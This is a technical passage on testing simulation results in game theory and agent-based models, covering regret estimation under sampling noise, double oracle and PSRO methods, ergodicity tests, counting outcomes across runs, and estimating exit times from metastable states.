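A grid of actions can also miss a gain if payoffs jump. In the auction above, a search over bids of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on finds no improvement, because 0.4 loses and 0.5 wins at a price equal to the agent's value. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (Pieroth and Sandholm, 2024) gives conditions under which a grid is enough. Roughly, the rivals' bids must be spread out, so that few of the jumps fall between neighbouring grid points. Bounding both the gain that the grid misses and the sampling error then gives an upper limit on regret. A trained opponent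 gives no such limit, so its failure to find a gain doesn't verify an equilibrium.

### When payoffs are themselves estimates

In many models, the only way to learn the payoffs is to run the simulation. Vorobeychik and Wellman (2008) call these simulation-based games in *Stochastic Search Methods for Nash Equilibrium Approximation in Simulation-Based Games*. Each run returns a noisy payoff for every agent, and the true payoff is the average over infinitely many runs.

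Sampling error can keep agents switching actions forever. Suppose action A is worth 10.0 to an agent and action B is worth 10.1, and the payoff from a single simulation has a standard deviation of 5. Each time the agent moves, it averages 100 new simulations of each action. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 5√(2/100), or about 0.71, so A has the higher average 44 per cent of the time. The agent would need about 27,000 simulations of each action to reduce that share to 1 per cent.

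Such a run is a noisy best-response dynamic, even if the modeller programmed no mistakes. As in logit dynamics, errors that reduce an agent's payoff a lot are rarer than errors that reduce it a little, and the run can stay near a metastable outcome for the same reasons.

A modeller can make the switching rare by letting an agent move only if its estimated gain is at least 1.5. But the agent then has a 76 per cent chance of missing a real gain of 1. If two agents could each gain 1 and the program stops as soon as neither moves, it has a 58 per cent chance of stopping in the first round.

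### Why the largest estimated gain is too large

Sampling error also biases the deviation test. Suppose an agent has 20 alternatives that are all worth exactly as much as its current action, so its true regret is zero. Suppose also that averaging 100 simulations of each alternative gives estimates with a standard error of 0.5. The highest of the 20 estimates will on average be 0.93 above the true value, and because the search selects the highest estimate, the agent will appear to have a regret of 0.93.

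The remedy is to use one set of simulations to choose the deviation and a fresh set to measure its gain. With 1,000 fresh simulations of the chosen action and 1,000 of the current one, the estimated gain is zero on average, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.44.

The fresh estimate measures the gain from one deviation, so the true regret may be higher if the search missed a better one. Setting an upper limit on regret requires a confidence interval for the gain from every alternative. With 20 alternatives and 1,000 fresh simulations of each, the margin that covers all of them at once is about 0.68. Reporting the largest gain among several agents also involves selecting from several estimates, so it requires a similar correction. With ten agents, a 99.5 per cent interval for each gives at least 95 per cent confidence that all ten intervals contain the true values.

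### How many simulations the test needs

*Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) notes that if every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, every estimated regret is within 2ε of its true value. The error can be twice as large because regret is the difference between two payoffs.

A true equilibrium can therefore have an estimated regret of up to 2ε, so a modeller who keeps only profiles with zero estimated regret may discard it. Keeping every profile with an estimated regret of up to 2ε retains all the true equilibria, but may also retain profiles with a true regret of up to 4ε. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) gives guarantees of this kind for a finite number of samples.

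The survey by Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, gives a formula for the number of simulations. If payoffs lie in a range of width c and the modeller wants K payoffs all within ε with probability 1 − δ, each profile needs

m = c² ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

simulations. Suppose two agents have ten actions each, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. Estimating the whole game means 200 payoffs and about 45,000 simulations for each of the 100 profiles, or 4.5 million in total. Testing one profile involves only that profile and its 18 single deviations, which takes about 635,000.

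The formula is conservative because it uses the range of the payoffs but not their variance. In an example with two bidders and 20 simulations per profile, Wellman and colleagues calculate that a variance-based bound guarantees payoffs only to within about 5.6. They also resample the recorded payoffs 50 times and recalculate the regret of the estimated equilibrium each time. The average regret is 0.24 and the 95 per cent level is 0.72, while the true regret is 0.01. Resampling is much more informative here, but it has no comparable guarantee and tends to overstate a regret near zero because noise can't push regret below zero.

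Correcting payoffs for known sources of randomness also reduces the number of simulations needed. In a supply-chain game where each simulation took seven hours of computing, much of the noise came from swings in consumer demand. Correcting each payoff for the demand in its simulation reduced the number needed by up to half.

### A guaranteed search against plain best responses

If a run fails the test, the modeller can look for an equilibrium with a search that Vorobeychik and Wellman designed to minimise regret directly. An outer search moves among profiles, and an inner search estimates each profile's regret by looking for each agent's best response. Both use simulated annealing, which always accepts an improvement and accepts a step that is worse by d with probability exp(−d/T). The temperature T falls to zero over time, so each search explores widely at first and later accepts almost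 no worse steps.

They prove that this search converges to the lowest possible regret, which is zero if an equilibrium exists. The proof requires continuous payoffs, bounded action sets and a search that can reach every part of them. Sampling errors must also shrink faster than the temperature, or the search could freeze at a profile whose estimated regret was low only by chance.

Iterated best response has no such guarantee outside special classes of games, but it reached lower regret in their experiment, a sealed-bid auction with five bidders in which the winner pays its own bid. However, this auction is unusually easy for it. If each bidder's value for the item is uniformly distributed and the rivals bid their full values, the best response is to bid 80 per cent of one's value, which is also the equilibrium bid. Their best-response runs start from bidding full value, so a single exact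 best response would reach the equilibrium. In the four-firm Cournot game, the same procedure eventually alternates between 0 and 60.

Sun, Ma and Mguni (2026), in *On the Geometry of Games and their Solvers*, tested a range of update rules on many two-agent games and found that none did best on all of them.

### Responding to a mixture of earlier strategies

Iterated best response discards each strategy once a better reply appears, which is one reason it can cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, it goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The double oracle method, which Brendan McMahan and others introduced in 2003, keeps every strategy found so far. It computes an equilibrium of the smaller game containing only those strategies, finds each agent's best response to that equilibrium in the full game, and adds these responses to the collection.

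Suppose both agents start with only rock. The best response is paper, so both add it. In the game with rock and paper, the equilibrium is for both to play paper, so both add scissors. With all three available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No strategy does better against that mixture, so the method stops.

The method must stop in any finite game, because every round before the last adds at least one strategy and there are finitely many to add. When it stops, no player can gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, so the current equilibrium is an equilibrium of the full game. In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibria of the smaller games are quick to compute, and all equilibria give the same payoffs. In other games, the result can depend on the starting strategies. For example, if the keyboard game starts with only QWERTY, the method stops at once at QWERTY/QWERTY.

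Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to games with too many strategies to search exactly. In their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), each strategy is a trained neural network, and simulations estimate how the networks do against one another. The modeller chooses which mixture of existing networks each new one trains against. Training only against the latest network gives iterated best response, while training against an equilibrium of the game restricted to the existing networks gives double oracle.

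With approximate responses, stopping no longer proves equilibrium. If training fails to find an improvement, the collection stops growing just as it would at an equilibrium. In Leduc poker, the agents that Lanctot and colleagues trained stopped improving while best responses could still gain against them. They measured this by adding up all the agents' regrets, a total that they call NashConv. (Many papers report exploitability instead. Timbers and colleagues define it as NashConv divided by the number of agents, but others do not divide, so figures for the same game can differ by a factor of two.)

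*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) reports that many programs stop when the equilibrium payoff changes by less than a threshold between rounds. That rule measures recent progress, not regret, which is how much an agent could still gain by switching strategies. Regret can even rise on the way to an equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues describe a game with four strategies in which adding them in order gives regrets of 3, 4, 5 and 0. An exact best response would go straight from the first strategy to the fourth, but a learner that finds only small improvements could follow the longer route.

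Recent work tries to improve approximate responses or reduce the resources needed to compute them. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) trains all the agents on the same recorded games. In Leduc poker, this stalled at a higher regret than standard PSRO because the recordings lacked many of the situations that a better strategy would reach. When the agents used the strategy being trained part of the time during recording, the method came close to standard PSRO with half as many training games.

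For two-player zero-sum games, they prove that the final regret is at most ε + 2Rδ, where R is the range of payoffs, δ is the share of exploratory play, and each trained response is within ε of the best one against opponents who explore. Their most successful version used δ = 0.5, which makes the bound at least R. Regret cannot exceed R, so the bound then rules out no possible value of regret, and the evidence for the method is experimental.

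Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, split regret into what agents could gain from strategies already in the collection and the extra they could gain from strategies not yet found. Their method gives each new strategy the weight it would have earned if it had been available from the start. They prove a bound on the first part, but measuring the second requires an exact best-response search of the full game. When they deliberately made the best responses imperfect, weighting by the full past record did worse than resetting all weights to equal in two of the three main games. Reducing the record's influence worked better. Their guarantees assume exact payoffs, so they do not cover payoffs estimated by averaging simulations.

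### What low regret leaves open

A profile with low regret need not be the only equilibrium. In the keyboard game, QWERTY/QWERTY and DVORAK/DVORAK both have zero regret.

A profile with low regret can also be far from any exact equilibrium. Suppose two agents each choose a number, and each loses the square of the difference between its number and 0.99 times the other's. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. If both choose 10, each could gain only 0.01 by moving to 9.9.

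Regret also does not measure how long a profile lasts when agents make mistakes. In the ten-agent game of safe and risky, both unanimous profiles have zero regret, but when agents make rare mistakes, the population leaves all-risky far sooner than all-safe.

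## Testing whether repeated runs reach the same outcome

The regret test covers one run at a time, and another run may end at a different equilibrium. If every run stops at a pure equilibrium, the program can list the final profiles. Comparing runs is harder when agents make mistakes or keep cycling, because two runs with the same long-run behaviour will be in different states at almost any step. The usual tests in this case compare averages over time.

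### Is a single run steady?

In 2012, Jakob Grazzini published two tests for agent-based models, which a modeller applies in sequence. The first checks whether a run's output is stationary, or statistically the same throughout. The modeller cuts a long run into windows of equal length and notes whether each window's average is above or below the average of the whole run. If the output is stationary, the windows above and below the average come in random order. If it drifts, the early windows tend to be on one side of the average and the later ones on the other.

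The runs test counts streaks (which statisticians call runs), meaning unbroken sequences of windows on the same side of the average. With m windows above the average and n below it, a random order gives 2mn/(m + n) + 1 streaks on average. For 50 above and 50 below, that is 51, with a standard deviation of about 5. The test therefore rejects stationarity at the 5 per cent level if there are fewer than 42 streaks or more than 60.

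Grazzini measured the test's error rates on artificial series of 100,000 steps with known properties. When every value was independent of the last, the test wrongly rejected stationarity about 5 per cent of the time, the intended rate, whatever the window length. A series that keeps 99 per cent of its previous value at each step is also stationary, but deviations from its average take about 69 steps to halve. Neighbouring short windows therefore tend to fall on the same side of the overall average, which causes false alarms unless the windows are long enough. For a random walk, which has no fixed average, the test rejected stationarity every time as long as there were more than 50 windows. Windows of 1,000 steps worked well for all three series.

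The result applies only to the quantity that the modeller averages. In another series, the random shocks became eight times larger halfway through. The window averages still passed the test, and only the averages of the squared values failed.

### Does one long run match many short ones?

A run may be steady and still differ from other runs. Grazzini's second test compares the averages of 100 windows of 1,000 steps from one long run with the averages of 100 separate runs of 1,000 steps, each with its own seed. If the model is ergodic, both sets of averages come from the same distribution. The modeller sorts all 200 averages by size and again counts streaks, this time of consecutive averages from the same set. If the two sets are thoroughly mixed, there are about 101 streaks. The test rejects ergodicity if there are 89 or fewer. The windows and the short runs must be equally long, because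 averages over longer periods vary less.

On ergodic series, this test gave false alarms in about 5 per cent of trials. When a random draw at the start of each run fixed the run's long-run average, the test detected the difference between runs in every trial. When the draw fixed only the size of the shocks, the test detected the difference in 20 to 30 per cent of trials if it compared averages, and in every trial if it compared averages of squares.

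Grazzini then applied both tests to a market of 22 computer traders, adapted from a 1993 model by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder. The traders name random prices, but never ones that would lose them money. Prices fluctuated around the same level in every run, and both tests rejected their null hypotheses only the expected 5 per cent of the time. In a second version, the first buyer drew a valuation between 200 and 300 at random, and the other traders anchored theirs to it. Each run had a steady price, but that price could be anywhere between 150 and 250, depending on the first draw. The second test rejected ergodicity in all 100 trials.

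The second test gives a false alarm if the short runs are still warming up. Suppose a series starts at 0 and on average closes 1 per cent of its distance from 100 at each step. Its first 1,000 steps average about 90, while almost every window of a long run averages about 100. The two sets of averages hardly overlap, even though the process is ergodic. To avoid this, Grazzini makes each short run 2,000 steps long and uses only the second half.

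Counting streaks is also a poor way to detect an outcome that few runs reach. Suppose the long run and 90 of the 100 short runs are at one outcome, and the other ten short runs are at a distant one. The averages from those ten runs form a single block at one end of the sorted list, while the other 190 averages mix as usual. The expected number of streaks falls only from 101 to about 96, so the test rejects ergodicity about one time in six. The ten runs would be easy to see in a plot of the 100 short-run averages.

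Neither test shows what happens after the runs end. The keyboard game with logit agents and β = 6 is ergodic but very slow to leave either equilibrium, so runs of a few thousand steps are too short to show its long-run behavior. Nearly all of them will end at the same equilibrium if they start at QWERTY/QWERTY, but they will end at different equilibria if they start at random.

### An automated diagnosis

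In both tests, the modeller must choose the lengths of the runs and windows. *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (Vandin, Giachini and colleagues, 2020) presents MultiVeStA, software that makes these choices automatically.

MultiVeStA first estimates when the warm-up ends. A common method, from 1983, is to average several runs step by step, plot the result and judge by eye where the curve flattens. MultiVeStA instead divides one run into 128 batches of 16 steps and ignores the first four batches. It then checks whether the remaining batch averages follow a normal distribution and whether neighbouring averages are nearly uncorrelated. If either check fails, it merges the batches in pairs, doubles the length of the run and tries again. Once a process has settled, averages over long enough batches should pass both checks, so MultiVeStA takes the run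 length at which they pass as the end of the warm-up.

The diagnosis then has four steps.

1. Continue the single run until the confidence interval for its long-run average is narrower than δ, a width that the modeller chooses.
2. Start new runs with different seeds, discard the warm-up from each and average the rest. Keep adding runs until the interval for their overall average is equally narrow.
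3. Compare the two estimates. If they differ by more than δ, the process is probably not ergodic.
4. If they agree, test whether the averages of the individual runs follow a normal distribution. If they do not, the runs may fall into separate groups.

If the first or second step never finishes, the process may have no steady state, or it may just need more time.

Vandin and colleagues tested the diagnosis on a betting market in which the price ends near 0.2 or 0.5, depending on chance events, and then added random noise to make the two outcomes harder to see. The single run averaged 0.498, while 2,604 runs averaged 0.426. With δ at 0.01, this difference was clear evidence against ergodicity, and the run averages also failed the normality test by a huge margin. The average of 0.426 implies that about a quarter of the runs ended near 0.2 and the rest near 0.5. In a version where the price keeps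 fluctuating around a single level, the two estimates were 0.4027 and 0.4035, and the run averages passed the normality test.

### When all the runs are still warming up

Runs can also agree before any of them has reached its long-run behaviour. In 2014, Willemien Kets and co-authors simulated a market in which three bettors with different beliefs repeatedly wager on an event. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for 100,000 steps each, discarding the first 90,000 as warm-up. They concluded that all three bettors could keep some wealth in the long run, and that the average market price matched the true probability of the event.

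Giulio Bottazzi and Daniele Giachini showed mathematically in 2019 that at most two bettors can keep any wealth, and that the price generally differs from the true probability. Vandin and colleagues then reproduced the simulations to find out what had gone wrong. They used software that estimated the warm-up lasted more than 4 million steps. For an event with probability 0.6, the original settings gave the bettors 8.9, 51.9 and 39.2 per cent of the wealth. With the longer warm-up, the shares were 0, 66.8 and 33.2 per cent, as the theory predicts.

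The 1,000 runs gave confidence intervals for the wealth shares less than a quarter of a percentage point wide, because all of them had moved about equally far from the same starting point. More runs would have narrowed the intervals around the wrong values without exposing this error.

The mistaken conclusion about the price also came from using too wide a margin of error. Kets and co-authors based the margin on the spread of the 1,000 individual run averages, but the mean of 1,000 runs is about 32 times more precise than the average from a single run. As a result, they missed a small, real difference between the price and the probability.

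### What a comparison of averages can miss

Suppose 100 separate pairs of agents each play the keyboard game without mistakes, from random starts. Each pair settles on either layout with probability one half, so every run stops at one of 2¹⁰⁰ equilibria. If the modeller records the share of pairs on DVORAK, the run averages form a bell curve around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the normality test detects nothing unusual. With δ at 10 points, the single run is also close enough to the overall average about 19 times in 20. Grazzini's second test would detect the difference, because all windows of the settled long run have the same average, while the averages of the short runs vary.

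The choice of what to record matters just as much. *Statistical Model Checking of Python Agent-Based Models* (Vandin, 2025) applied the diagnosis to Thomas Schelling's segregation model. Agents from two groups live on a grid, and those with too few neighbours from their own group move to random empty cells until they are satisfied. Vandin recorded the share of satisfied agents. The single run gave 1.02 and the average of 30 runs gave 0.98, which counted as agreement because δ was 0.1. (The share can exceed 1 because Vandin added random noise to each reading to help the algorithm handle runs that stop changing.) Once nearly all agents are satisfied, the share is close to 1 whatever pattern the groups have formed. The diagnosis therefore found no sign of non-ergodicity, but it could not test whether the runs had reached similar patterns.

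Both papers leave counting a model's long-run outcomes to later work. Two applications of MultiVeStA from 2026 do not use the ergodicity diagnosis and instead estimate averages at chosen times. *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who either exploit a known technology or search for a better one. The paper notes that early discoveries can lock the economy into growth or stagnation, but it reports average output over all runs, which cannot show how many runs grew and how many stagnated. For some parameter values, the runs varied too much for the average to reach the required precision. Either separate growth regimes or a single wide distribution could produce that much variation.

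Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model*, apply the method to a simulated economy of firms, banks and households. Reaching the chosen precision took between about 1,450 and 14,000 runs on average, depending on the experiment and the quantity measured, compared with the 50 or 100 that modellers often use. Even 1,450 runs would almost certainly include an outcome that occurs in 1 per cent of runs, but a modeller who saved only the averages would not see it.

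### Grouping the final states

To count outcomes, a modeller has to compare the final states and decide which differences matter. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues, 2026) compares 54 versions of the rules of the segregation model. In some versions, agents move only to cells that fully satisfy them. If the agents are very demanding, almost no such cells exist, so hardly anyone moves and each run ends close to its own random start. These runs all have different outcomes when compared cell by cell, but the same outcome when compared by the average share of neighbours from an agent's own group. In other versions, dissatisfied agents move to any empty cell, and demanding agents keep moving forever while that average stays near one half.

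Boke and colleagues also measured segregation by the number and size of clusters and found the same three classes of behaviour, so their conclusions do not depend on one measure. But their main diagrams give a single value for each setting, which cannot show whether runs with identical settings split between integrated and segregated outcomes.

*Trail systems self-organize through individual route optimization* (Wallace and Berdahl, 2026) compares the complete final states of repeated runs. In the model, ten walkers cross a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each taking the easiest route to its next destination. Every crossing makes a cell easier to cross again, so the walkers respond to the trails they have all made. Wallace and Berdahl kept the settings fixed, varied the walkers' starting positions and ran each simulation for 20,000 steps. They report 64 runs for each setting in the methods section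 but 128 in the main text.

Each final state consists of 10,000 numbers, one for each cell. Wallace and Berdahl used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of cells that vary most between runs, to reduce each state to two numbers and plot it as a point. For some settings, the points formed several separate clusters. Snapshots taken during these runs showed that early differences led to different trail networks, which also differed in how efficiently they connected the destinations. For other settings, all the runs developed towards one shape. Wallace and Berdahl judged the clusters by eye and acknowledge that they may have missed some outcomes.

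The dip test, which J. A. Hartigan and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985, checks whether a distribution has more than one peak. It uses one number from each run, measures how far the distribution of these numbers is from the nearest single-peaked distribution, and compares that distance with those that arise by chance in samples of the same size from a uniform distribution. A skewed distribution with one peak can fail a normality test, but skew alone does not count against it in the dip test. A clustering algorithm cannot establish how many outcomes there are, because many such algorithms divide the points into as many groups as the modeller requests, even if the points form one cloud.

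A modeller who tries several measures and tests the one with the clearest gap will find two peaks too often, for the same reason that the largest estimated gain overstates regret. It is safer to choose the measure using half the runs and test it on the other half.

Noise can also merge two peaks. In one version of the noisy betting market, the two outcomes are 0.3 apart, but each reported price has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.29. A chart of the last price in each run would have only one peak. Averaging the last 100 prices of each run reduces the error's standard deviation to about 0.03, which separates the peaks clearly.

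### How many runs are enough

If a run reaches an outcome with probability p, then n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For an outcome with a probability of 5 per cent, 30 runs have a 21 per cent chance of missing it, and it takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. For small p, getting below 5 per cent takes about 3/p runs.

| Probability of the outcome | Chance that 30 runs miss it | Chance that 100 runs miss it | Runs needed to bring the chance below 5% |
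|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | Below 0.01% | 14 |
| 10% | 4% | Below 0.01% | 29 |
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 2% | 55% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 299 |

Finding every outcome takes more runs than finding a particular one. If there are ten equally likely outcomes, 30 runs miss at least one of them 37 per cent of the time, and it takes 51 runs to bring that below 5 per cent.

If all n runs agree, a modeller can use the same formula to conclude only that, with 95 per cent confidence, the other outcomes together have a probability of at most about 3/n. For the trail settings that seemed to have only one outcome, this limit is 4.6 per cent if there were 64 runs and 2.3 per cent if there were 128.

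When the runs reach several outcomes, the Good–Turing estimate gives the total probability of those not yet seen. It is the number of outcomes that occurred exactly once, divided by the number of runs. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose 60 runs reach one outcome 38 times, another 15 times, another 4 times and three more once each. The estimate is 3/60, so the next run has about a 5 per cent chance of reaching a new outcome. This works because any of the 60 runs could equally have come last, and the last run would have reached a new outcome only if no other run had reached it.

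The estimate is useful for games with many equilibria. If a game has 50 equally likely equilibria, 50 runs will reach about 19 of them exactly once, which gives an estimate of about 37 per cent. The true probability that another run reaches an unseen equilibrium is about 36 per cent on average. If no outcome occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, but rare outcomes may still exist. The estimate also depends on how the modeller groups the final states. If every slightly different trail network counted as a separate outcome, nearly all would occur once and the estimate would be close to 100 per cent.

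Detecting a difference between two versions of a model also requires enough runs. Davide Secchi and Raffaello Seri reviewed 55 agent-based models from management and organisation journals published between 2010 and 2013. Vandin and colleagues report that most of these studies had inadequate statistical power (too small a chance of detecting a real difference), mainly because they used too few runs. If the averages of two versions differ by half a standard deviation, 20 runs of each detect the difference only about a third of the time. It takes about 64 runs of each to detect it 80 per cent of the time, a common standard.

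In a large economic model that Vandin and colleagues tested, the number of bankruptcies varied far more between runs at some times than at others. A fixed 100 runs gave low statistical power when the variation was greatest. Letting the software add runs where they were needed, up to 378, kept the power above 80 per cent throughout.

### Separating seeds from starting points

In many programs, one seed controls both the starting profile and the chance events that follow, so when two seeds give different outcomes, the modeller can't tell which of the two caused the difference. A modeller can separate them by using one random number generator for the starting profile and another for the later events.

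| Question | Starting points | Seeds for later events |
|---|---|---|
| Can chance alone change the outcome from this start? | One | Many |
| Does the start matter when later events follow no random draws? | Many | Not needed |
| How often does each outcome occur overall? | A new random one for each run | A new one for each run |
| How much of the variation comes from the start, and how much from chance? | Many | At least two for each start |

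Wallace and Berdahl varied the starting positions, but their walkers also receive new random destinations during each run. Unless those destinations were the same in every run, the separate clusters could come from either the starting positions or the destinations.

Running each start twice shows how much of the variation in outcomes comes from the start and how much from the order of updating. In the second fire-sale example, all agents end up keeping their assets with probability 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0, depending on the start. If the four starts are equally likely, two runs with independently drawn starts reach the same outcome half the time, while two runs from the same start do so 78 per cent of the time. The second figure would be 100 per cent if only the start mattered and 50 per cent if only the order of updating mattered. The start therefore accounts for 56 per cent of the variance in outcomes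 and the order of updating for the other 44 per cent.

Reusing seeds helps when a modeller compares two versions of a model. If the same random events affect both versions in similar ways, much of their effect cancels out in the difference. When the paired results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, the comparison needs only a fifth as many runs as it would with independent seeds to reach the same precision. The modeller should analyse the difference within each pair, because the usual tests for comparing two averages assume independent samples.

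Pairing runs of two versions by seed works only if each random number serves the same purpose in both. A single extra draw in one version shifts all later draws and can destroy the match. Using a separate generator for each agent or type of event prevents this. Reusing seeds does not help find new outcomes from the same starting state.

Pairing can also measure how quickly the starting profile stops affecting a simulation. The modeller starts two runs from different profiles and gives them the same random numbers. If the runs reach the same complete state at the same step, they remain identical from then on. The share of pairs that have not done so by a given step estimates an upper limit on how much the choice between those two starting profiles can still change the probability of any event.

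When agents in the keyboard game make a mistake one time in ten, they choose DVORAK with probability 0.9 if their partner uses it and 0.1 otherwise. Both runs share a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the agent whose turn it is chooses DVORAK if the number is below its probability in that run. Runs that start at the two equilibria then meet after 11 steps on average, whereas without mistakes they never meet. In supermodular games, the modeller only needs to pair runs from the highest and lowest profiles, as in the two-run check for a unique equilibrium. But a failure to meet does not prove that the start matters, because a poor way of sharing the random numbers can keep two runs apart even when the process is ergodic.

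## Testing whether an outcome is permanent or only long-lived

If repeated runs settle near different outcomes and are still there after T steps, then the starting point or early random draws still affect the outcome at step T. The effect lasts at least T steps, but the runs don't show whether it ever ends. Over T steps, a process that changes outcome once every 100T steps gives almost the same output as one that never does.

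The choice of T can therefore decide what a study reports. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated agents who copy the majority of their neighbours while a committed minority tries to overturn the existing convention. They estimated how large the minority must be to convert half the population. The estimate fell as they lengthened the runs from 200 to 1,000 and 5,000 steps, and in most settings the minority won given enough time, so many conventions that looked stable at 200 steps were only long-lived.

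If the committed agents never move, nothing in the model is random after the start, so a run that repeats its complete state, including the agents' memories, has a permanent outcome. This follows from the model's rules. Simulation alone can show that an outcome ends or lasts at least a certain time, but not that it is permanent. Logit agents in a finite game can leave any profile, so for them the useful question is how long an outcome lasts.

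### Measuring exit times

The most direct test is to start many runs in the outcome being tested and record when each one leaves it. Much of the method comes from chemistry, where a simulated molecule can spend nearly all its time in one shape before changing to another.

The modeller first has to define what counts as an exit. In the keyboard game with payoffs of 3 and 2 and β = 3, half of the departures from QWERTY/QWERTY lead straight back, so it is safer to count an exit only when the run reaches another outcome or passes a point from which it seldom returns. In *Metastable lifetimes in a kinetic Ising model*, Rikvold, Tomita and colleagues studied a model of magnetism that closely resembles logit agents on a grid. They counted an exit once about 13 per cent of the grid had changed over, and a cutoff of one half gave almost the same lifetimes except in very strong or very weak magnetic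 fields. Waiting for every agent to switch can be misleading. Montanari and Saberi found that on some small-world networks, small, tightly connected groups delay the last stages of the new action's spread.

Each run also needs time to settle inside the outcome before timing starts. *The parallel replica method for simulating long trajectories of Markov chains* (Aristoff, Lelièvre and Simpson, 2014) uses the fact that a run has the same probability of leaving at every step once it has settled into the quasi-stationary distribution. According to *A Generalized Parallel Replica Dynamics* (2014), settling typically takes on the order of 1/(λ₂ − λ₁), where λ₁ is the exit rate and λ₂ is the next-slowest rate at which the process loses its dependence on where in the state it began.

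#### Runs that never left

Some runs will still be at the outcome when the simulation stops. Their exit times are censored, meaning that the modeller knows only that they exceed the length of the run. Leaving these runs out makes the outcome look shorter-lived than it is. For example, if 100 runs of the keyboard game start at QWERTY/QWERTY and last 500 steps, about 46 of them reach DVORAK/DVORAK. Those runs take 224 steps on average, whereas the true mean is 810.

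If the exit rate is constant, the remedy is simple:

exit rate = number of exits / total steps that all runs spent inside.

The 46 runs that left contribute about 10,300 steps, and the 54 that stayed contribute 27,000. Dividing the total of 37,300 steps by 46 exits gives an estimate of 811 steps per exit, close to the true value of 810. The typical relative error of such an estimate is about one over the square root of the number of exits, which is 15 per cent here.

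*Precisely controlled colloids* (2024) reports that the bias arises whenever a noticeable share of runs has not yet reached the target. In *Short-Time Infrequent Metadynamics for Improved Kinetics Inference* (2024), about 7 per cent of the molecular simulations never left, enough to make the average exit time too low. The paper instead plots the logarithm of the share of runs still inside against time and takes the exit rate from the slope. When the exit rate is not constant, *Structural Determination vs Stochastic Events* (2026) fits a more general distribution. Each completed run contributes the probability of its exit time to the fit, and each censored run contributes the probability of lasting at least as long as it did.

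#### Is the exit rate constant?

The formula for the exit rate assumes that the rate is constant, so the modeller should check whether runs leave at the same rate early and late. One way is to divide time into intervals and compare the number of exits per step spent in the state across intervals. Another is to compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution of exit times and the one that a constant rate implies.

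Pal, Mazzaferro and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient strategies for obtaining accurate kinetics from biased simulations*, applied it to 400 simulations of a protein unfolding. The largest gap was 0.029, below the 5 per cent cutoff of 0.068 for 400 runs. (That cutoff assumes a rate known in advance. For a rate estimated from the same runs it is about 0.054, which their data also pass.)

A metastable state should have a constant exit rate, but a few dozen exits can reveal only large departures from this. A rate that falls over time suggests that the suspected outcome is really several outcomes, some easier to leave than others. A rising rate suggests that the runs are progressing towards the exit, as on the long path in the section on potential games. In both cases, a single average lifetime is a poor description.

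### When no run leaves

Suppose n runs each spend T steps inside an outcome and none leaves. If the exit rate is constant, every step counts as a separate trial, and the 3/n limit from the previous section applies with nT in place of n. With 95 per cent confidence, the exit rate is at most 3/(nT) and the average lifetime is at least nT/3. For 100 runs of 10,000 steps, the average lifetime is at least about 333,000 steps.

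The limit depends only on the total simulated time, so many short runs are as good as one long run, provided each has settled first. It also means that no feasible amount of simulation is enough for some models, such as the 100 logit agents on the complete network.

With no exits, the modeller cannot check whether the rate is constant, and the bound can be badly wrong if it is not. For example, with 20 agents on the long path, a full run needs about six million draws. If 100 runs from the beginning of the path last a million draws each, none reaches the end, and the formula gives an average time of at least 33 million draws, even though nearly every run would arrive after roughly six million. Without assuming a constant rate, the data support only the much weaker conclusion that at most about 3 per cent of runs from that start leave within a million draws.

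### Raising the noise

When exits are too rare to observe, a modeller can lower β until they become common, measure the average exit time at several values, and plot its logarithm against β. The average time to cross a barrier in the potential grows roughly as exp(β × barrier height), so the points approach a straight line whose slope is the barrier height.

Auletta and colleagues give transition probabilities for two-agent coordination games, which allow an exact check. For the keyboard game with payoffs of 3 and 2, the barrier to leaving the worse equilibrium is 2.

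| β | Average steps from the worse equilibrium to the better | Natural logarithm | Slope since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2.90 | – |
| 2 | 112 | 4.72 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 810 | 6.70 | 1.98 |
| 4 | 5,965 | 8.69 | 2.00 |

Extending the line from β = 4 to β = 6 with a slope of 2 predicts a mean exit time of about 326,000 steps, which matches the exact value to three digits. Observing 30 exits directly at β = 6 would take almost ten million steps.

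If agents make mistakes at a fixed rate ε, the logarithm of ε replaces β, and the slope estimates the number of mistakes needed. For the ten agents in the safe–risky game, the slope is 3.2 between error rates of 10 and 5 per cent and 3.8 between 5 and 1 per cent, and it approaches 4 as the error rate falls.

#### Why extrapolation can fail

If the logarithm of the average wait rises in a straight line with β at high noise, the line may not continue at low noise, because a different exit route can take over. Suppose a process leaves by a wide route with probability exp(−3β) per step and by a narrow one with probability exp(−β)/100,000. The average wait is about 400 steps at β = 2 and 8,100 at β = 3, and nearly all exits are by the wide route. Extending the line to β = 8 predicts a wait of 26 billion steps, but the actual average is about 300 million, because the narrow route has the lower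 barrier and by then accounts for almost every exit.

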